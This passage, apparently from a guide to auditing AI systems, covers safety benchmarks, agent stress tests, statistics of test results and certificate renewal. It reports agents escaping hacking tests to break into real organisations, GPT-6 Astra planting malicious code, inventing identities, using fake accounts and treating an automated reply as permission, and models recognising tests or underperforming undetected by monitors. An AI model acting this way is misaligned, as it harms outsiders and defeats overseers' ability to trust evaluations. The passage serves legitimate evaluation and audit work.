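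Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses only the questions it should. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A model that refused everything would therefore fail, although it would get a perfect score on the MLCommons benchmark. However, these refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% rule also appears in the main requirements.

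The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A good filter therefore cannot help a poor model pass, but the test also does not measure what users see. The standard does not call for testers to disguise their questions, which makes this closer to an evaluation than a stress test.

Another weakness is that all risks share a single pass mark. A system can pass with 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000, whether those answers contain insults or calls for terrorism. None of the 31 risks deals specifically with hacking or weapons, which were the main concerns in Anthropic's tests.

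### Testing systems that act

When a chatbot fails a test, it produces bad text, which the tester can delete. An agent can also send emails, run programs and log in to other computers, so its tester has to provide an environment where it can do these things, decide what it may access, and read a record of its actions that may cover many hours of work.

Some tests of agents look for ways an outsider could take control. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its experts then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which the attacker manipulates the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and under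 certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Separate tests of the software and the model could easily have missed the combined attack.

Other tests give the agent a difficult task and check whether it breaks the rules to finish. In the summer of 2026, several agents did so outside the test.

### Tests that reached real systems

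In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, also during hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

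AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI later found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some targeted real people and organisations. In one run, an agent offered a public software project a contribution with hidden malicious instructions, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

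AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so no barrier failed in this case. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions named the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as off limits, but according to OpenAI they did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

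Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the internet, but not by the attacks themselves, since the classifiers were off. The criticism seems fair. AISI had good reasons for each decision, but together those decisions left everyone outside the test protected mainly by written instructions, which were incomplete.

Within an hour of the first alert, AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also halted all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Over the following days, staff checked every run for similar behaviour, using automated searches and manual review. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its evaluations and said more work remained.

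The incidents suggest some basic precautions. The test environment should have no route to the internet unless the test needs one, and someone should check this by trying to connect from inside. AISI has used AI models to search its own research platform for configuration errors. The agent's instructions should specify what it may do as well as what it may attack. Someone also needs to watch the runs live and be able to stop them, since an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the record.

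### Simulated targets

To test whether an agent will attack outsiders, a tester can include simulated outsiders in its environment. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release and published the results in September 2026. It gave the agent a security task with a limited scope, in an environment that included a simulated internet. AISI then counted how often the agent, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people trust and install.

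According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security warnings. AISI then made the instructions stricter and limited the task to a list of local machines and programs, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the imitation internet.

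The 29.2% figure partly reflects the design of the test. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. The two older models never asked for permission. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block these attacks, so the figure is not an estimate of how often customers would see such attacks.

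OpenAI ran its own test and got the opposite ranking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its programming tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because a model can behave better than another during ordinary programming but worse during a hacking exercise, where the task involves attacking systems. AISI's test is more relevant to a company that wants to use the model for security work.

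A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, and both organisations list this as a limitation. Such recognition is difficult to prevent. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of its research, although AISI had tried to hide such clues.

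Tests run in isolation can still be useful. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all the runs took place without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The successful models built or repaired their own tools when needed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

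The safeguards were off again, and no human defenders were watching the network. AISI had also made a configuration error that let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The results therefore show what the models can do when starting inside a network, but not whether they could have got there on their own. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

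## What passing or failing a test shows

Most stress tests produce a count, such as six successful attacks in 50 attempts or none in 1,000. To base a decision on that count, the auditor has to estimate how often the system would fail on requests she did not try.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each request, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and treat any higher value as ruled out with 95% confidence. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

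If a system handles 3,000 test requests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the public then sends it 10 million similar requests, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 10,000. To lower the limit to ten failures in 10 million, the auditor would need 3 million test requests without a failure.

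The shoe shop's auditor tried 1,000 times to obtain other people's orders and failed every time, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Her evidence on the manager story is weaker. It worked six times in 50 before the fix, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 5% to 24%. After the fix it failed all 50 times, so the rate could still be as high as about 6%. The fix probably helped, but if the story still worked one time in 20, a retest of that size would miss it about 8% of the time.

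Test sets can also be smaller than they look. If an auditor writes 100 versions of each of 30 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, she has 30 independent results rather than 3,000. If none of the attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is then about 10%.

### Attackers who try again

If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, an attacker who makes *k* independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 3,000 requests in which no attack succeeds cannot rule out a success rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. Whatever the size of a clean test, it cannot rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the auditor would almost certainly break the system.

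According to a November update from the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ is about 0.5. A test that tried each attack only once would then find that the safeguards held 93% of the time, which sounds much better than failing about half the time within ten attempts.

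OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has newer figures for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent that reads it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks per query, up from 96.23%. The formula turns the two rates into an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once:

| Attempts | At 96.23% resistance | At 99.79% resistance |
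|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

These figures are rough because both rates are averages over many attacks. Some attacks may work nearly every time and others never, so the formula overstates the chances of someone who keeps repeating an attack that never works.

Treating attempts as independent understates a competent attacker's chances. Attackers read each refusal, drop what fails and build on what nearly worked, so their later attempts are better. The 3/*n* limit is also too low for them, because it covers only requests like those in the test, and they are searching for one that is different. In the shoe shop, the courier story worked twice in 50 attempts just after the manager story had failed 50 times. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of others can succeed on their first try.

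A tester can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by measuring repeated attacks directly. OpenAI lets automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI used attackers that had played no part in the model's training and found an improvement over earlier models, though the result still depends on how good those attackers were.

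### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that each answer has been labelled correctly, but the judge model in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark v0.5 makes many mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked it against 921 items with known labels and reported a "false non-violating" rate of 17.1% and a "false violating" rate of 29.7%.

They do not define these percentages, but 17.1% must be the share of unsafe answers that the judge passes, and 29.7% the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. No other sensible reading fits their figures for rival judges. One rival had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and another had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all the answers, at least 84.8% of the set would have to be unsafe and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible because the two add up to more than 100%. Treating them as shares of each judge's verdicts leads to a similar contradiction.

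Suppose this judge flags 35% of a system's answers as unsafe. If the true share is *t*, the judge flags 82.9% of the unsafe answers and 29.7% of the safe ones:

0.35 = 0.829*t* + 0.297(1 − *t*)

*t* = (0.35 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) = 0.053 / 0.532 ≈ 0.10

The true rate of unsafe answers is about 10%. To check this, suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. The judge flags 83 of the unsafe answers and 267 of the 900 safe ones, for a total of 350, so about three quarters of the answers it flags are safe.

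The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false-positive rate. If the judge flags 27% of safe answers instead of 29.7%, the corrected rate rises to 14%, and if it flags 32%, the corrected rate falls to 6%. An auditor who corrects for judge error therefore needs a large set of human-labelled answers, preferably from the system she is testing.

A judge's error rate on one kind of answer may not apply to another. The judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers in the labelled set, which Goel and colleagues had altered with their attack techniques. At that rate, it would have flagged about 29.7% of answers to the benchmark's undisguised requests even if every answer had been safe. It flagged 20.1% on average, so its false-alarm rate must be lower on those requests. Some of the benchmark's 19.81-point drop under attack may therefore come from the judge rather than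 from the models.

Such a judge would also flag about 890 of 3,000 safe answers, so a run with no flags is nearly impossible. People have to review the flagged answers. They also have to sample the answers that passed, because a judge that misses 17.1% of unsafe answers raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 3.6/*n*.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on that model, objects that the evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

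### Requests unlike those of real users

A larger sample measures the failure rate more precisely, but only for the kinds of requests in the test. Suppose an auditor leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use and that the system fails on half the time. In 10 million real requests, it would cause 50,000 failures, five times the limit she calculated from 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing another 3,000 requests of the kinds she had already included would not reveal the problem.

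Goel and colleagues' benchmark covers only English conversations with a single user message. It therefore doesn't test for an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over 20 messages, and MLCommons sending more single messages wouldn't change this.

The mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It chose hard cases because recent models had scored almost perfectly on the older tests, which left little room to measure progress.

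Test results are harder to generalise for agents, because their behaviour depends on the tools, files and other agents around them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

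### Training to the test

Engineers can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer elsewhere, even if they aren't trying to cheat. They fix the failures they know about, and a published test lists known failures.

The usual defence against training to the test is to keep some questions hidden. MLCommons gives developers a practice set for its main safety benchmark but keeps the official set hidden. If a model scored much better on the practice set, that would suggest it had learned those questions rather than how to respond safely in general. OpenAI applied the same idea in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data.

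Hidden questions offer less protection if they closely resemble the public ones. A model trained to refuse one kind of role-play will probably refuse new examples of it, but may still be vulnerable to a trick that neither set contains.

A developer's knowledge of a past incident can limit what passing a test shows. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The drop is too large to dismiss, but OpenAI knew about this failure and had reason to train against it, so the result is better evidence about similar situations than about new ones. A rate of 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. At 95% confidence, the true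 rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 runs with no failures, or 0.3% after 1,000.

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training. The company added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave better during a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart, much as a driver may slow down for a speed camera and accelerate once it is out of sight. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

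*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered questions about them, such as whether the interaction served a real need or existed to measure performance. Because some questions work better on some models than on others, Li and colleagues chose up to five for each model from a list of 20.

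They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

Small differences between these scores may reflect the choice of records. In a separate experiment, all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this effect but did not apply it in their comparison of all 12 models.

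They also measured what models do when asked, which is different from what models do unprompted. They assume, without having tested it, that the models answered honestly, and so treat their scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition.

It is hard to measure how often models spontaneously recognize a test, because they rarely mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signals of six downloadable models when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator, then used the difference to sort other prompts. In each model's most informative layer, this method separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. They also collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test,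 and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such a sign. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between the test questions and real conversations. Even so, an auditor who only searches a model's text for the word "test" will miss many cases of recognition.

Larger commercial models can be more likely to mention that they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

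A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Bharadwaj describes work by AISI and the company Goodfire which found that newer downloadable models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

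The most direct way to test whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour is to change the model's internal signals. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of one such experiment. Suppressing the signals for evaluation awareness made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the operator, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than it did in tests. It also suggested a harmless explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots bad requests, in which case it would do the same with real ones. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported concerning hints of evaluation awareness, with apparently modest effects on behaviour.

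Modest effects in one company's experiments are some reassurance, but an auditor with only black-box access cannot repeat those experiments. She may not know whether a test makes the model look better or worse than it is. As Li and colleagues point out, a model that recognises a simulation may behave badly because it expects no real consequences. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

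Clean trials can give an auditor less evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 600 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the 3/*n* limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined downloadable models in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, and attributed their recognition of the test more to how plausible the task was than to how realistic the scenario looked. Adding convincing email addresses to an implausible task may therefore do little to hide the test.

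### One failure, many passes

One confirmed failure proves that the system has a weakness in the version and settings the auditor tested. Even a thousand later passes do not disprove it, though they may show that the weakness is rare or that a fix has worked. The failure gives little indication of how often users will encounter the weakness.

Passing a test shows only that the risk is limited under the conditions of that test. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, but it sometimes attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation. Companies and regulators would be wrong to assume that the 0% rate in OpenAI's test applies to the model under all conditions.

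Test results are still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that they are among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Many decisions require only a comparison. A company choosing between two models, or deciding whether to install an update, may not need the exact failure rate. If both systems are tested with the same attacks, judge and budget, many of the measurement errors affect them equally. GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to prompt injection cut failures per query from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold. This comparison is useful even if neither figure predicts how often real attacks will succeed.

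A comparison between two versions of a system is unreliable when an error affects one version more than the other. The new version may have learned from the test that its predecessor failed. It may also be better at recognising tests, as the newest models were in all three families that Li and colleagues compared, so a better result could partly reflect that ability. Repeating the comparison with new attacks addresses the first problem, and measuring how often each version recognises the test gives some idea of the second.

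The choice of measure can also produce the wrong ranking. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares how models respond to prompts about biological research. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones. A ranking by refusal rate would put Kimi K2.6 first, although it barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

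## How often audits are repeated and when a certificate lapses

The shoe shop's certificate was accurate on 1 July but became misleading in August, when the AI company replaced the model behind the assistant. A certificate can also go out of date if someone discovers a new attack, even if the system hasn't changed. An auditor therefore has to decide how often to repeat the audit and what should happen to the certificate between audits.

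### Three rhythms

Brundage and colleagues propose examining each part of an AI company about as often as it changes. Some parts need a deep review once or twice a year, some need a review whenever a particular event occurs, and some need constant monitoring by software. How often an auditor should look also depends on the size of the risk and the assurance level.

The yearly or half-yearly review covers slow-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, how staff respond to incidents and whether people feel free to raise concerns. It relies on interviews and documents, so it can reveal that nobody follows a written procedure. It misses whatever happens between visits, and it can miss technical failures when the paperwork is in order. In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through vulnerabilities that it knew about and had not patched. Gomez and colleagues point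 out that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures.

Even matters that usually change slowly can change quickly at an AI company. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. New teams and reporting lines can make last year's findings about decision-making unreliable.

Event-triggered reviews follow a training run, a release, further training of an existing model, or an incident. The auditor checks whether the company had its safeguards in place and good reasons to go ahead. These reviews catch new risks around the time they appear, but only if someone notices the event and tells the auditor. She may never hear about a small change to a filter or a gradual shift in how people use the system.

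Gomez and colleagues describe a "rapid assurance" review that takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. After an incident, such a review also takes up the time of the people trying to repair the damage.

Automated monitoring compares the system's behaviour and settings with those the auditor approved, and raises an alert when they differ. It can detect a replaced model or a disabled filter long before the next audit. It also saves staff from collecting the same logs and reports for every audit. But it detects only what somebody has programmed it to measure. It won't reveal that a manager overruled the safety team, or detect a jailbreak unlike any of its test requests. Someone also has to audit the monitoring software, and its logs add to the data that could be stolen.

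In the shoe shop, the monitor would detect the new model in August and alert the auditor, who would then rerun her attacks on the assistant. At the next yearly review, she might ask why the shop had no agreement with the AI company for advance notice of such changes.

### Fixed intervals and the pace of releases

Most existing schemes set their intervals in years, and the EU's AI Act sets the longest. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, either because they belong to a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) or because of their use, such as choosing between job applicants (Annex III). A notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products, can issue certificates for some of these systems. Under *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system. The provider can extend it after a reassessment,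 for another term with the same maximum length.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to carry out "periodic audits" of the provider's quality management system between assessments. This system covers the provider's procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. The notified body may also run further tests on the certified systems. The annex sets no interval, so one notified body could audit every six months and another every two years.

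According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for every high-risk use listed in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider that assesses its own system gets no certificate from a notified body and so has no expiry date to meet, but it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, extends the periodic audits to Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the law was published on 24 July 2026. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) still lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if existing product law gives them that option and they have applied the relevant technical standards.

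None of these intervals has been tested in practice yet. The high-risk rules start to apply only in late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by CERRE, a think tank on European regulation.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. Certification normally follows a three-year cycle, with a surveillance audit every year and a full audit before the certificate expires. Because the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, a company can in principle keep it while replacing every model it uses.

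DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires selected banks and other firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers imitate attackers known to threaten the firm, and they work on its live systems. Supervisors can ask for tests more or less often.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published controls for companies that build applications on top of AI models, as the shoe shop did. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) require an independent assessment at least once a year, and more in response to significant changes or emerging risks. Under the guidelines, auditors also check whether a company's existing security reports covered AI-specific risks, since a company can have a current security certificate from an examiner who never looked at its chatbot.

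Gomez and colleagues put the pace of major AI model releases at roughly one every 110 days. The last column of the table shows how many releases would fall within each interval at that pace.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Longest interval | Major releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex I | High-risk product | 5 years | 17 |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | System for a high-risk use | 4 years | 13 |
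| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | 3 years, with yearly surveillance | 10 |
| DORA | A financial firm's live systems | 3 years | 10 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI application and its controls | 1 year | 3 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about 30 times before a four-year certificate expired.

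The comparison overstates the problem with these intervals. A certificate covers one system, which does not change when a competitor releases a new model. In the EU, a provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment even if the certificate's four- or five-year limit has not passed.

Newly discovered attacks remain a problem. If a system never changed, its certificate could still be valid four years later, even if the auditor had tested only the attacks known at the start. Annex VII allows the notified body to run further tests but does not require it to. The Cloud Security Alliance's wording is better on this point because it requires a new assessment in response to an emerging risk alone.

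Threats can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still directing the cyberattacks that criminals carried out with its model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this example to argue that a company should revise its audit plan during the year. Professional standards for internal auditors require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter.

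### What a certificate must state

A reader must be able to tell whether a certificate applies to the system in front of her. The shoe shop's certificate might therefore contain the following entries.

| Entry | Shoe shop's certificate | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Website assistant, with the model's version number | Whether the shop still uses that model |
| Configuration | Retrained classifier switched on; clerk approves refunds above £25 | Whether the safeguards are still in place |
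| Standard | Retailers' association code, with its edition | What the assistant had to do to pass |
| Test dates | 1 June to 1 July | Which attacks were too recent to be in the test |
| Assurance level | Limited | How much confidence the conclusion deserves |
| Conditions | Shop reports any new model, classifier or refund rule | What would make the certificate unreliable |
| Expiry | 31 December, or earlier if a condition fails | Whether the certificate is still current |

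A certificate under Annex VII must give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for its validity, the data needed to identify the system and, under Article 44, the period of validity. The certificate and its annexes must also contain all information relevant to evaluating whether the system conforms. Annex VII doesn't mention test dates, though a notified body might include them under that general rule. It also has no equivalent of an assurance level.

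Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to identify the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the system, and to define in advance which changes would require a new evaluation. The audit report behind the certificate should also list what the auditor left out and why, because running out of time is very different from being refused access by the company.

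A version number is useful only if it changes whenever the model does. If a company switches to a weaker model while its servers are overloaded, a customer may still see the same name.

### Live certification

An expiry date is a guess about how long an audit's conclusion will remain true. Brundage and colleagues suggest replacing or supplementing expiry dates with live certification, in which a certificate stays valid only while its conditions hold. The company keeps an up-to-date record of those conditions. When one of them changes, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviews the change.

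Under an ordinary certificate, the shoe shop could advertise its July result until 31 December, even though the new model arrived in August. A live certificate's status would change to "under review" on the day the model arrived. The auditor would rerun her attacks, and then restore the certificate, attach new conditions or end it.

Similar rules exist in other fields. Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to have its approval amended if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

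Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the notified body before it makes a change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate under Article 44, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The finding does not itself end the certificate, which can remain in place while the provider works on the fix. These steps affect only the certificate, and authorities have separate powers to take a system off the market.

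Live certification has two weaknesses. The company usually knows about a change before anyone else and has a commercial reason to call it minor. Automated monitoring helps, but it can miss a change to the model that doesn't visibly affect the responses to the few requests it sends.

The other weakness is excessive caution. If every small adjustment triggers a review, the certificate will be under review most of the time and customers will learn to ignore the warning. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to justify a reaction.

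### What counts as a material change

AI auditors have no accepted equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use to decide whether an error in the accounts is large enough to matter. The closest legal equivalent is the EU's definition of a "substantial modification". The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the original assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

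CERRE applies this definition to an imaginary retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later starts using the system to assess current employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this probably a substantial modification, because the system's purpose, data and functions have all changed.

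Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the system works for different demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the predictions.

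The last case resembles the shoe shop's. It seems the clearest of the four to an auditor, because all her test results came from the old model. Legally, though, the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment provided for such an update.

This gives providers a reason to describe as many future changes as possible in the original assessment. That can be sensible, since a hospital does not want to wait for a new certificate every time a vendor recalibrates a tool on data from recent patients. But a provider that assesses its own system would write the plan for these changes, approve it, and later decide whether a change falls within it. A plan that permits "routine updates to the model" without setting limits on performance would permit almost any change to the model.

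CERRE's hospital example shows that even a well-planned update to one system can cause problems in others. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the same score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested. The alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it and no single vendor has made a substantial modification.

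A more basic problem is that the legal test compares a modified system with the one originally assessed, and general-purpose chatbots usually have no such assessment. If a developer lets a chatbot use tools and plan its own work, the chatbot may become much more dangerous, but there would usually be no earlier assessment to compare it with.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, as the EU's guidance on medical devices already does, and include numerical thresholds where practical. It also suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in rules that spare them frequent reassessments, although the analysis presents its views as the author's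 alone.

Some of the more useful questions come from draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. They are whether a software update gives attackers new ways in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These questions suit AI systems well because an auditor can answer them partly by testing.

### How many trials a retest needs

An auditor can also define a material change by its effect on test results. She repeats her tests after each update, and the certificate lapses if the failure rate has risen by more than an agreed amount. This avoids arguments about whether a new filter counts as a large change, but it works only if the test is large enough to detect the rise.

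Suppose a system used to fail on 1% of requests and an update has raised this to 2%. The auditor runs *n* trials before the update and *n* after it. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. She also accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when nothing has changed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the usual approximation is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

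The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With failure rates of 1% and 2%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

She needs about 2,300 trials in each round. On average she would see 23 failures in the earlier round and 46 in the later one. If she saw exactly 23 in the earlier round, she would need at least 39 in the later one to conclude that the system had changed.

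The shoe shop's auditor used 500 ordinary refund requests in her evaluation. If she repeated it at that size, she would detect a doubling from 1% to 2% only about a quarter of the time. A retest that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect a real change.

The required number depends heavily on the two rates:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Trials needed in each round |
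|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
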